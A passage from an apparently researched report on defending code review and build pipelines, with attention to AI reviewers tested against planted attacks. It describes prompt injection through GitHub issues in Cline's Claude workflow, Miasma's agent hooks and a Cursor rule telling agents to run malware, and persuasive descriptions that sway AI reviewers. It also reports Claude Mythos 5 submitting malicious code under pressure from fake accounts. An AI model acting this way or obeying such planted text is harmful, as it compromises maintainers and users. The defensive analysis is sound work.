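| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is a ratio of odds, so it sounds larger than the change in the detection rate. Across both flaws, reviewers found 12% without the instruction and 54% with it, which is still a very large improvement for one sentence of advice. Adding a checklist made no statistically significant difference, even though the short one pointed more or less directly at both flaws.

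Participants in the first group often said they were thinking about something else, such as the code's structure or readability. Others did not know that MD5 was unsafe, and a few thought security was somebody else's job. The only one in this group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Telling reviewers to look for flaws can direct their attention but can't give them knowledge they lack, which may be why so many people missed the flaws even when they were looking for them.

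Outside an experiment, few reviewers seem to look for security problems unprompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software, what they focused on during code review. Only nine mentioned security. When then asked about security, 111 said they always considered it. The 12% is therefore probably closer to everyday review than the 54%. Both figures are imprecise, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment quit before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

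A team could add the instruction to every pull request, but nobody knows how long the effect would last, since people tend to stop noticing a sentence they read repeatedly. The instruction might also raise the false-alarm rate. The experiment could not measure how often reviewers who see the instruction reject a harmless change, because every participant reviewed the same flawed one.

### How planted changes differ from mistakes

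Braz and colleagues inserted their flaws on purpose, but they chose ones that developers often introduce by accident. Planted changes can be easier to catch than such mistakes. Code that steals credentials has to read them and send them somewhere, and neither step belongs in a library that converts dates. A reviewer can question that code without special knowledge of cryptography. A weak hash, by contrast, appears where a reviewer would expect a hash, so an experiment that uses one may underestimate how well reviewers catch openly malicious code.

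An attacker can avoid this problem by planting a vulnerability to exploit later. The change then looks like a mistake, as the Minnesota patches did, and the rates at which reviewers catch accidental flaws become a more reasonable guide. Those rates may be too optimistic, because an attacker, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, can choose the place where reviewers are least likely to see the flaw.

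Attackers can also try again. If reviewers catch 80% of planted changes and an attacker submits five, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Wu and Lu make this argument without the numbers. It assumes that a rejection doesn't make later attempts harder, but maintainers may ban or ignore a contributor they have caught. The attacker can easily return under a new identity, though, and an AI agent can create identities and write the patches with very little human effort.

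In the AISI incident of July 2026, a real maintainer rejected malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted. This is encouraging because, unlike volunteers in an experiment, the maintainer had no warning of a test and was under pressure from the model's fake accounts. But it is a single case, and the maintainer may have rejected the pull request for reasons other than recognising an attack.

### Review when AI writes most of the code

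Maintainers and volunteers looked at the code in these cases, but as AI tools produce more code, a growing share may have no human reader. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

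The number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

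None of this caused a visible rise in bad code. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written pull request, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that such measures miss many defects and failures.

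Revert and merge rates are almost useless for judging whether reviewers catch planted changes. Developers undo a change when they notice that it has broken something, and a well-made planted change breaks nothing that its victims would notice. Even if the company had found and removed a few, those reverts would have been too few to notice among 196,212 pull requests. The merge rate would look the same whether reviewers were reading carefully or approving everything that passed the tests.

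The fall in human review, from 89% to 68% of pull requests, matters more. If a reviewer who looks at a planted change has a 50% chance of catching it, people would catch about 45% of planted changes at the old rate and 34% at the new one. This assumes that planted changes are as likely as any others to go unread. The real loss is smaller if the company mostly skips review for trivial changes, and larger if its reviewers also read faster than before. There is some sign that they did, since approvals without any comment roughly doubled while the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. But an approval without a comment can follow a careful reading, so we can't tell from the study how much less carefully people were reading.

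By the end of the study, almost a third of the company's pull requests had no human reviewer, so any review before the merge was done by AI tools. The shift may be slower elsewhere, because this company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged their use.

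## What AI reviewers catch in pull requests

An AI reviewer is a program that gives a pull request to a language model and posts the model's comments. Its review is often the only one. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a test of such tools, reports that more than half of the pull requests that a bot reviewed had no human activity afterwards.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer receives roughly what a person would see on the pull request page: the added and deleted lines, the title and description, the commit messages and any comments. Many reviewers can also call tools. In *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), the model could search the rest of the code and read the commit history before it approved or rejected a change. If a pull request changed how the date library reads time zones, a reviewer with these tools might look up every function that relies on the time zone code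 and open the ones that seem risky.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested how much this extra reading helps. They gave their own reviewer 19 vulnerable pull requests from project histories. When it saw only the changed lines, it found the flaw and gave correct evidence for it in 6 cases with GPT-5.5 and 6 with DeepSeek v4-pro. The full version, which also collected related code and checked each suspicion in a separate step, did so in 12 cases with GPT-5.5 and 10 with DeepSeek. The two versions differed in several ways, so the related code may not explain all of the improvement.

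Access to the whole repository isn't enough. Chen and colleagues let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, search freely through three projects where the evidence of the flaw was in a separate file that did a similar job. Codex blocked the change in four of six runs but never found the actual flaw. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that the hard part is knowing which file to compare.

AI reviewers usually leave a set of comments. GitHub says its Copilot reviewer normally finishes in under 30 seconds and by default leaves a review that doesn't count as an approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 1, 2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request looks ready, and a project can now let Copilot's approval count toward the number required before a merge. The feature is still in public preview.

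An AI reviewer may also skip files. Qodo, which sells a competitor to Copilot, points out in *GitHub Copilot code review* that, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot doesn't review several file types. These include dependency-management files, where a pull request would add a malicious dependency. Qodo also notes that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the rules for its own review. A person should look at any pull request that edits those instructions.

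### What counts as a detection

A reviewer can reject a planted change without noticing what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues describe a pull request that let users resume a saved AI session by supplying its number. The code did not check that the session belonged to the user's project. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how a web page displayed secrets. A developer could have fixed that problem and resubmitted the code with the project check still missing.

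CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable pull requests but identified the real flaw in only 16. Where the flaw was a missing check, which has no line of its own for a reviewer to point at, it blocked 9 of 14 and identified the flaw in 3. The test may be a little unfair to CodeRabbit because the researchers' own tool had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws.

Both Chen and colleagues and Melo and colleagues therefore score the verdict and the reason separately. Testers also need to count useless comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests reviewers on ordinary bugs, measures the share of known defects that a tool finds and the share of its comments that a developer could act on. A tool that finds the bug but also makes many useless comments does well only on the first measure.

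An unexpected comment may still point to a real problem. When people went through the same 50 pull requests repeatedly to compile an answer list for *CodeReviewBench*, each new pass found real problems that the previous one had missed. The list also lacked 41 groups of concerns that at least three tools had raised. Testers who plant a change know what they planted, but they can't be sure that their harmless examples contain no accidental flaws.

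### 208 planted attacks

In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) report the most thorough test of AI reviewers against planted changes. They planted 208 attacks in ten open-source projects, including the website-building framework Django and the ticket-sales system Pretix. The attacks weakened protections such as permission checks, logins and payment rules.

Wang and colleagues built the attacks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent looked for things that could go wrong in each project, wrote a complete harmful change, and wrote a test that carried out the attack. That test had to fail on the original program and succeed on the altered one, while the project's ordinary tests still passed. The agent then divided the change into two to eight parts, usually two or three. Removing any one part had to disable the attack without breaking the program. Two people checked each case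 for plausibility, agreeing on 94.1% of their judgements before discussion.

Each attack appeared in four presentations:

- The whole attack arrived in one pull request.
- Each part arrived in its own pull request.
- The parts arrived separately, with 16 genuine, harmless pull requests among them.
- Each part shared a pull request with a genuine change, under a description that covered both.

The researchers ran three review tools with two models each. In all four presentations, the tool reviewed one pull request at a time. An attack counted as detected if at least one comment named what the attack made possible and linked that to a pull request containing part of the attack.

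| Model | Review tool | One pull request | Separate parts | Parts among 16 harmless requests | Parts combined with genuine changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Copilot Code Review | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Copilot Code Review | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
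| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Even with the whole attack in front of it, the best system missed about one in five. The worst missed more than half.

Dividing an attack into parts left detection unchanged or raised it by up to five percentage points. One likely reason is that the reviewer gets several chances, since a good comment on any part counts as detection. Combining each part with a genuine change lowered detection by 10 to 18 points compared with separate parts. This was the hardest presentation for five of the six systems, and detection rates across all six ranged from 29% to 69%.

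Detection rates depended on the tool as well as the model. When a whole attack was in one pull request, Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate ranged from 56% in OpenCodeReview to 67% in Claude Code. The tools give the model different information and prompt it for a verdict in different ways, so a model's results in one tool are weak evidence of how it would do in another.

### Many changes in one review

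Some teams might prefer to review all of a release's changes at once. Wang and colleagues tested this too, by giving the model the attack and up to 24 harmless pull requests together in a single review. All three tools used Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Review tool | Reviewed separately, none added | Reviewed separately, 24 added | Reviewed together, none added | Reviewed together, 24 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
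| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 50% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 60% | 67% | 22% |
| Copilot Code Review | 62% | 54% | 61% | 22% |

The harmless pull requests did little to reduce detection when the tool reviewed each request separately, but they cut it by 39 to 45 points when the tool reviewed the requests together in a shared window. There, the tool missed about four in five attacks even though the window contained all the evidence.

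When Wang and colleagues disabled the commands for reading earlier commits, detection among 16 harmless requests fell by 4 to 11 points. A reviewer seems to do best when it focuses on one change and can look up the project's history when needed.

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a similar design at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. Its AI reviewer, BewAIre, checks nearly 10,000 of the company's pull requests a week. BewAIre performed worse on very large changes, so Datadog made it divide them into smaller pieces, review each piece and keep the most severe verdict. Splitting a change raises the chance of a false alarm. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of triggering one, and the pieces are independent, a harmless pull request with seven pieces has about a 7% chance (1 − 0.99^7).

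### A correct description and no alarm

One recorded miss in PRWeaver involved the "trust this browser" option, which lets people skip part of a login on a computer they have used before. The website recognises the browser by a stored cookie. The attack removed the link between that cookie and the user's password, so a stolen cookie would keep working after the victim changed the password. It also lengthened the period for which the site accepted the cookie, so the cookie would still work after it should have expired.

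The AI reviewer found both edits and described them correctly, but it called them deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and gave no warning. It didn't work out what a thief could do with the two together. The test required a comment about the danger, so this counted as a miss. A test that accepted any mention of the altered lines would have counted it as a catch.

The same gap appears in other tests. Chen and colleagues' test included 37 pull requests that openly removed a security protection. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in all 37 but blocked only 26. Melo and colleagues saw models describe memory errors accurately without mentioning that an attacker could exploit them. On use-after-free bugs, the kind that the Minnesota researchers tried to put into Linux, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30% for giving a security reason and GPT-5.5 scored 20%.

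A team can partly guard against this by asking its AI reviewer a more specific question than "Is this change acceptable?", which lets the reviewer answer that weaker security was a reasonable choice. The team could instead require the reviewer to state what each change to a login or permission check newly allows, and to send any such change to a person. A person would then have seen the browser edits and could have asked why they were needed.

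### What limits the PRWeaver figures

All 208 attacks were in application code, so the figures don't measure how well the same tools would examine an install script, a build pipeline or a new dependency. The attacks introduced weaknesses for someone to exploit later, not openly malicious code. Of the 208, 195 were in Python projects.

Each system reviewed each presentation of an attack once. With 208 attacks, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so small differences in the first table could be chance. The drop in the shared window is far too large to be chance. Individual verdicts are much less stable than the averages. When Chen and colleagues ran their reviewer twice on 44 vulnerable pull requests, up to a quarter of the verdicts changed.

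DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the language models under test, determined which comments counted as detections, without being shown which system had written each one. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to check its decisions, but they don't report how often their labels matched. Any bias towards the DeepSeek system can't have been very strong, since that system came last in every column.

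Most seriously, Wang and colleagues don't report how often the tools flagged harmless pull requests as attacks. If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pull requests, a batch of 24 would produce at least one false alarm about 71% of the time. By comparison, *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports false alarms in 0.2% of runs for Lily, a tool that checks commits by running the code.

### Newer models and harmless changes

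Newer models have since replaced PRWeaver's. Chen and colleagues ran their reviewer with some of these newer models on 63 vulnerable pull requests and 50 harmless ones that contained the complete fix for a matching flaw. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 43 of the vulnerable pull requests and 5 of the harmless ones. With DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 vulnerable and 4 harmless ones. The reviewer also identified the right flaw and gave sound evidence for 41 of the vulnerable pull requests it blocked with GPT-5.5 and 44 of those it blocked with DeepSeek v4-pro.

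These averages combine kinds of flaw that the models detected at very different rates. Both models identified all 37 flaws where the pull request visibly removed a protection, but each identified three of seven flaws where a fix had left out a necessary check. An overall detection rate for AI review therefore depends heavily on how many flaws of each kind the testers included.

Planted changes are so rare that false-alarm rates of 8% and 10% would be unworkable if they applied to every pull request. The rates are probably lower for ordinary pull requests, because the harmless examples all dealt with security-sensitive code, and a spelling correction should be easier to recognize as harmless. But a team would still have to measure the rate on its own pull requests before letting the reviewer block any.

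*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested even newer models on code with 159 known vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected about 94% of it at the first attempt, but a contributor who could revise and resubmit eventually got 33 of the 159 approved. The 94% isn't comparable with PRWeaver's rates because it includes rejections for any reason. The vulnerabilities were also public, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

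Gong and colleagues then tried stricter reviews on those 33 cases. Sonnet 5 caught 23 when its instructions told it to check whether the revised code removed the underlying danger. It caught 20 when it also had to run a static analysis tool, which searches code for known dangerous patterns. Fable 5.1 caught 18 with the ordinary instructions. Better instructions therefore helped somewhat more than a different model, but they also cost more, at $52 of model use for the 33 cases compared with $12 for the ordinary review.

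Some of this improvement may be luck. The researchers chose the 33 cases because the ordinary review had failed on them, and they didn't rerun that review for comparison. Verdicts vary between runs, so a second ordinary review would probably have caught a few of them too.

The stricter reviews did not reject more good code. Gong and colleagues gave all six versions of the reviewer the genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, and they approved the fixes in all 198 reviews. This is encouraging, but with only 33 fixes, each version's results are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 9%.

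Datadog claims far fewer false alarms for BewAIre, which looks for malicious intent instead of general security flaws. Its first version wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless pull requests. After spending six months improving the instructions and adding examples and rules for known safe patterns, Datadog reported a rate below 0.03%. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that would mean about three false alarms, few enough for a security team to investigate.

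Lamb and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate, but one can estimate it. They report a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5%, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that pass. If 99.97% of harmless changes pass, the detection rate must be at least

2 × 93.5% − 99.97% ≈ 87%

Datadog's AI reviewer may have missed about one in eight malicious changes in the company's test collection. Datadog also says the reviewer caught every malicious commit in a set from known npm compromises. Both figures come from Datadog, which sells the product, and the developers kept adjusting the reviewer as they learned from its errors. Even so, it makes sense that a reviewer would find openly malicious code more easily than the subtle weaknesses in PRWeaver.

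### Protecting the verdict

Melo and colleagues found that a persuasive pull request description could get an AI reviewer to approve code it had rejected under a different description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted this much better than weaker models. They recommend that a reviewer list the claims in a pull request and check each one against the code or independent evidence. For example, if the description says another function already performs a deleted check, the reviewer should find that function before approving the deletion.

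Letting the same agent review and merge a pull request adds another risk, because the agent may mistake an outsider's text for trusted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can make this mistake, including when they handle pull requests. The agent's own conclusion that a review took place is therefore poor evidence that it did.

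A project can avoid relying on that belief by tying each approval to the exact commit that the reviewer examined. The system that runs the review, which the contributor can't edit, should record the verdict and the hash that identifies the commit. Ordinary software then blocks the merge if the recorded hash is missing or differs from that of the commit waiting to be merged. This check doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text can't affect it.

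The hash comparison also prevents someone from getting harmless code approved and then adding something else. GitHub applies the same principle when it dismisses Copilot's approvals after new commits arrive. But if the reviewer approved a planted change, the hash will match and the change will go in.

A correct verdict also doesn't help if the code has already run. In February 2026, an account that claimed to be an AI agent, hackerbot-claw, opened two malicious pull requests in one of Datadog's public projects. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds after the first one appeared. But the project's build pipeline did not wait for a review, and had run the attacker's command after 17 seconds. That attempt failed, but the second one, 18 minutes later, worked. BewAIre flagged it too, but the attacker still added a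 new branch containing a harmless commit to the repository. Datadog's rules on who could change the main branch prevented anything worse.

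## Build files, workflow files and settings that run commands

Datadog's pipeline ran the attacker's command without waiting for a review because nobody had configured it to wait. Such configuration contains little program logic and often fits on one screen, but it determines which commands run, when they run, and which credentials they can access. One new line in the date library's manifest can run a program on every machine that installs the library, while new code in the library itself does nothing until a program calls it.

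### What starts each command

| File | What starts the command | Permissions it runs with | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest with an install script | Someone installs the package | Those of the person, agent or build machine installing it | One added line that names a command |
| Build file for compiled code | The installer compiles the package | The same | A short list of source files and settings |
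| Build or test command in a manifest | Someone, often an agent, builds or tests the project | Those of whoever runs it | One changed line |
| Pipeline workflow file | An event, such as a new pull request, a new issue or a set time | Those of the pipeline, sometimes with publishing credentials | Indented settings and the names of outside tools |
| Editor task | A developer opens the folder | The developer's | A small file in a folder whose name starts with a dot |
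| Agent hook | A coding agent starts a session in the folder | The developer's | The same |

Many of these lines only name a program in another file. To judge such a line, a reviewer has to find and read that program, and the pull request page won't show it if it was already in the repository.

Build files for compiled code are easy to overlook. If an npm package has such a file but no install script, npm still compiles the package, and the build file can run its own commands. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* mentions a 157-byte build file from June 2026 that started a credential-stealing program.

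An agent hook is a command that an agent runs at a fixed moment, such as the start of a session. According to Tenable, hooks are ordinarily used to set up the working environment, load credentials and check tool versions. A new hook in a pull request may therefore look routine.

Workflow files are harder to judge because the danger often depends on who can trigger them. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) explain in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* that an outsider with no right to change a project can still start its workflows by opening an issue or a pull request. If a workflow pastes the pull request's title into a command, the outsider can write a title that runs as part of that command. In August 2024, a workflow in Azure's Karpenter Provider project fetched code from an outsider's copy of the repository and ran it with the project's own privileges, and the code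 stole credentials.

Workflows also use *actions*, ready-made steps that other people write. A workflow usually names an action by a version label, which the action's owner can later point to different code. In March 2025 attackers altered a popular action, tj-actions/changed-files. Fares and colleagues report that this compromised tens of thousands of workflows that had not fixed the action to one exact commit. Those projects' workflow files did not change, so their reviewers had no diff to read.

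### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm (self-spreading malware) that steals cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and uses them to plant itself in more packages and repositories.

Miasma's first known victim was Red Hat, at the start of June 2026. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* quotes the security company Cloudsmith as saying that the attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and pushed commits that nobody reviewed. The commits added a small workflow file that requested a short-lived publishing identity, which the attackers used to publish 32 malicious package versions on npm.

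On June 3 the worm published 57 malicious packages on npm. SafeDep describes a parallel attack that did not go through npm. An attacker pushed the same commit to five projects by one maintainer within 49 seconds, including mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages.

The commit was labelled as a dependency update but changed no dependencies. It added a 4.3-megabyte malicious program and five ways to start it. The attacker added start-up hooks for two coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and a task that the editor VS Code runs when a developer opens the folder. For another editor, Cursor, the attacker added a written rule asking its agent to run the program. The attacker also replaced the project's test command. None of the new settings files was longer than 15 lines, and the malicious program counted as a single added line, so the commit's line count would not have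 shown a reviewer how large the program was.

Developers could safely download a copy of the project but not open it in one of these tools, because the tools ran commands from a project's settings much as if the developer had chosen them.

Code review could not catch the commit because the attacker pushed it straight into the main branch. SafeDep thinks a script did this with a stolen token, but has not confirmed how the attacker got in. The commit message also contained a marker that stopped the build pipeline from running, so any scanner that ran as a pipeline step would have missed the commit. SafeDep searched GitHub for the start-up hooks and found them in 123 repositories. That is a minimum, since the search covers only each repository's default branch. SafeDep found the worm through its small settings files because GitHub's search does not index files as large as the malicious program.

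One infected repository was Microsoft's Azure/durabletask. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) traces a commit there to a contributor's compromised account. The commit message described a change to the source code, but the five files it added were all tool settings or the malicious program. In May, attackers had used the same account to put three malicious versions of the durabletask package on PyPI. According to *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections* (Jones, 2026), Kurmi suspects that some stolen credentials were not replaced after that attack, but also considers it possible that the worm infected the contributor again.

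GitHub's automated detection flagged the infection a few hours after the malicious commit, Jones reports, and on June 5 it disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. Developers elsewhere noticed when their pipelines broke, because one of the disabled repositories held an action that many of them used to deploy software to Azure.

The evidence doesn't establish that all 73 disabled repositories were compromised, although TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* treats them all as such. Microsoft said only that it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and had restored some after review. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* argues that GitHub selected repositories by organisation and ownership, since those disabled included documentation for Windows drivers.

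### The Cline release

Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm. On December 21, 2025, its team added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new GitHub issue and helped sort it. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and the workflow let Claude run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

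The workflow had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (files that later runs can reuse) with the workflow that published nightly test releases. Willison (2026) explains that both workflows used the same name for their cached dependencies. An issue containing a prompt injection could make Claude run shell commands that replaced the cached files, and the release workflow would then run the replacements with access to publishing credentials. Khan adds in *Clinejection* that the credentials for nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones.

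Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. Nobody at Cline dealt with the report for 39 days, until he published it on February 9. Cline's team then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour and started replacing credentials. But they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

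On February 17 somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0. The only changes from the previous release were in the manifest, which had a new version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline's main program file was byte-for-byte identical, so someone who examined only that file would have found nothing. The team published a corrected version about eight hours later. Rizwan does not say who noticed the unauthorised release.

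Rizwan stresses that no malicious code reached anyone. The attacker chose not to send any, but could have used the same line in the manifest to install almost anything.

### How common are risky settings?

Cline's December workflow was an *exposure*, a setting that makes an attack possible, and somebody later used it in an attack. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) counted exposures in the configuration of coding agents on GitHub. They found 9,295 repositories through topic labels, public lists and plugin marketplaces, then discarded those with too little configuration to study, which left 3,171. Of these, 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills and tool servers, and 511 were collections of skills.

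| Finding | Setups | Skill collections |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server package without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that approves broad tool use in advance | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| **Any of these three exposures** | **409 (15.4%)** | **19 (3.7%)** |
| Helper agent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill without its standard header | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
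| Skill header without a description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |
| **Any of the six findings** | **475 (17.9%)** | **35 (6.8%)** |

The last three findings are format errors, not security problems. Kapner and colleagues defined a collection as having no settings for tool servers or command permissions, so the zeros for those settings don't mean that collections are safer.

The most common exposure was a tool server that wasn't pinned to a specific version, found in 24.5% of the setups that configured any tool server. The next time the agent starts, it may fetch a newer, possibly malicious version of the server's package, even if the project's own files haven't changed. Pinning the version prevents this, although the package's own dependencies may still change.

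Kapner and colleagues checked their findings with a second program, which downloaded the flagged repositories again, applied the same rules and confirmed about 98.7% of the findings it could decide. They then counted each repository at most once per rule, which gave 744 cases. A language model judged 158 of these that depended on context, such as a setting that might only be a template. One of the researchers then reviewed the cases by hand and agreed with the earlier labels in 93.3% of 743 cases, but in only 70.7% of the 157 among them that the model had judged.

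The second figure is worse than it looks. Kapner and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of how far two judges agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the cases that the model judged, κ was 0.23. The person and the model agreed only nine percentage points more often than the roughly 62% expected by chance. This matters little for the totals. Accepting every disputed case would raise the number of setups with any finding to 488, and rejecting every one would lower it to 474.

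The two programs agreed on a more serious error because both used the same wrong rule. They counted a broad permission to use the file-searching command "find" as permission to run anything, because find can launch other programs. But according to Claude Code's documentation, such a permission does not automatically approve using find to launch them. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

The hand check covered only flagged cases, so nobody knows how many exposures the scanner missed. The counts also don't show how many of the settings anyone could exploit. A broad permission may be deliberate, and the agent may run in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. For example, an experimental rule looked for components that could read credentials and pass them to other components that send data out. It flagged six repositories, but one was a false match on a token-counting pattern, and the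 other five used a key in the normal way, with the service that had issued it.

Miasma planted a start-up hook that runs one particular script, and none of the six categories covers such a hook. A repository could therefore pass all six checks and still be infected. Conversely, most of the 409 exposed setups may never be attacked.

### Who approves changes to these files?

Coding agents now write some of this configuration. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied about 33,600 pull requests from five agents. About 7% of them changed pipeline files, and projects merged 67.8% of those, compared with 71.8% of the rest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted agents' pull requests by purpose instead of by the files they changed, and found higher merge rates for pipeline tasks (79%) and build tasks (74%) than for most others. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026)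 found that developers often merged agents' build changes with little manual editing.

Ghaleb suggests that most pipeline changes from agents may not need extra scrutiny, partly because builds succeeded about as often after these changes as after other changes. That is good evidence that the agents write working configuration, but it doesn't justify relaxing a security review, because a competent attacker also wants the build to succeed.

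A project can assign owners to sensitive files and block any pull request that changes one until an owner approves it. That way, someone who should know why the file matters sees the change. The closest evidence that this helps is the experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which reviewers found far more flaws when told to look for security problems. But that experiment used ordinary Java code and had no ownership rule, so it doesn't give a detection rate for this defence.

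Ownership rules also work only if the project blocks direct pushes. Miasma pushed its commits to mantine-datatable without opening pull requests, so an owner would have had nothing to approve. The block has to apply to administrators too, because a worm that steals an administrator's token also gets any exemption the administrator has. Changes to the list of owners must also require an owner's approval, or an attacker can edit the list first.

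### Workflow linters

A linter is a program that checks files against a list of rules. Fares and colleagues ran nine linters for workflow files on 2,722 workflows from 388 repositories belonging to companies such as Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. They grouped the linters' rules into ten common weaknesses, and no linter covered all ten. When they checked a sample of 54 workflows by hand, linters that covered the same weakness differed substantially in how many real cases they found and how many of their warnings were correct. The researchers recommend combining linters that complement each other.

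The study measured how well linters find weaknesses, not how well they find planted changes. A linter that warns about actions not pinned to a fixed commit could have protected a project from the tj-actions attack. It would be less likely to catch a workflow like the one at Red Hat, because ordinary release workflows also request a publishing identity. That workflow was malicious because an intruder had added it, and a linter doesn't check who added a file.

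### Install scripts and trust prompts

If npm is set to run install scripts only with the user's consent, attackers can't rely on those scripts running. Expert Insights reports Intel 471's forecast that such measures will make simple install-time attacks less reliable. The setting doesn't affect editor tasks, agent hooks or test commands, all of which Miasma used. It helps against build files only if it also stops npm from compiling packages automatically.

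Requiring approval can also fail to stop malicious scripts. If a user has approved a package's scripts by name, the approval may carry over to a later malicious version. A coding agent that sees an error about a blocked script may try to fix it by allowing the script.

The main safeguard for editor tasks and agent hooks is a prompt that asks whether the user trusts the folder. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* claims that developers click through these prompts without reading them, but does not measure this. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reports that several hooks in the same family of worms ran with no prompt. Those hooks may have run in different tools, or in folders that the user had already trusted. A one-time prompt is particularly weak for trusted folders, because someone who trusted a project in May could download an infected update in June without being asked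 again.

Tools can also block certain settings whatever the user clicks, so the user doesn't have to notice them. According to documentation that Kapner and colleagues cite, Claude Code version 2.1.257 stopped letting a project's own settings turn off the tool's permission checks.

### Alerts on build-file changes

Alerting on every change to a listed file should catch nearly all planted changes to those files, because it doesn't depend on judging whether a change is malicious. The drawback is false alarms. If 7% of Datadog's 10,000 weekly pull requests changed pipeline files, as in Ghaleb's sample, its security team would get about 700 alerts a week, which would take nearly 120 hours to check at ten minutes each. Datadog's real share may be quite different, but alerts on manifests and agent settings would add to the total.

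A more practical alert could fire only when a change adds a start-up hook, an install script or a task that runs when a folder is opened, which most pull requests never do. SafeDep advises teams to treat unexpected settings files for coding tools as possible signs of an attack. The alert could also compare the commit message with the commit's contents. The mantine-datatable commit was described as a dependency update and the durabletask commit as a source code change, but neither contained any such change.

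The alert has to run outside the project's pipeline because Miasma's commits stopped the pipeline from starting. It must also cover direct pushes and every branch.

### A harmless two-line change

Suppose a company tests its defences on a private copy of the date library. The testers change two lines in the manifest, raising the version number from 4.1.2 to 4.1.3 and adding an install script that sends a unique number to their server. Cline's unauthorised release contained the same two kinds of change.

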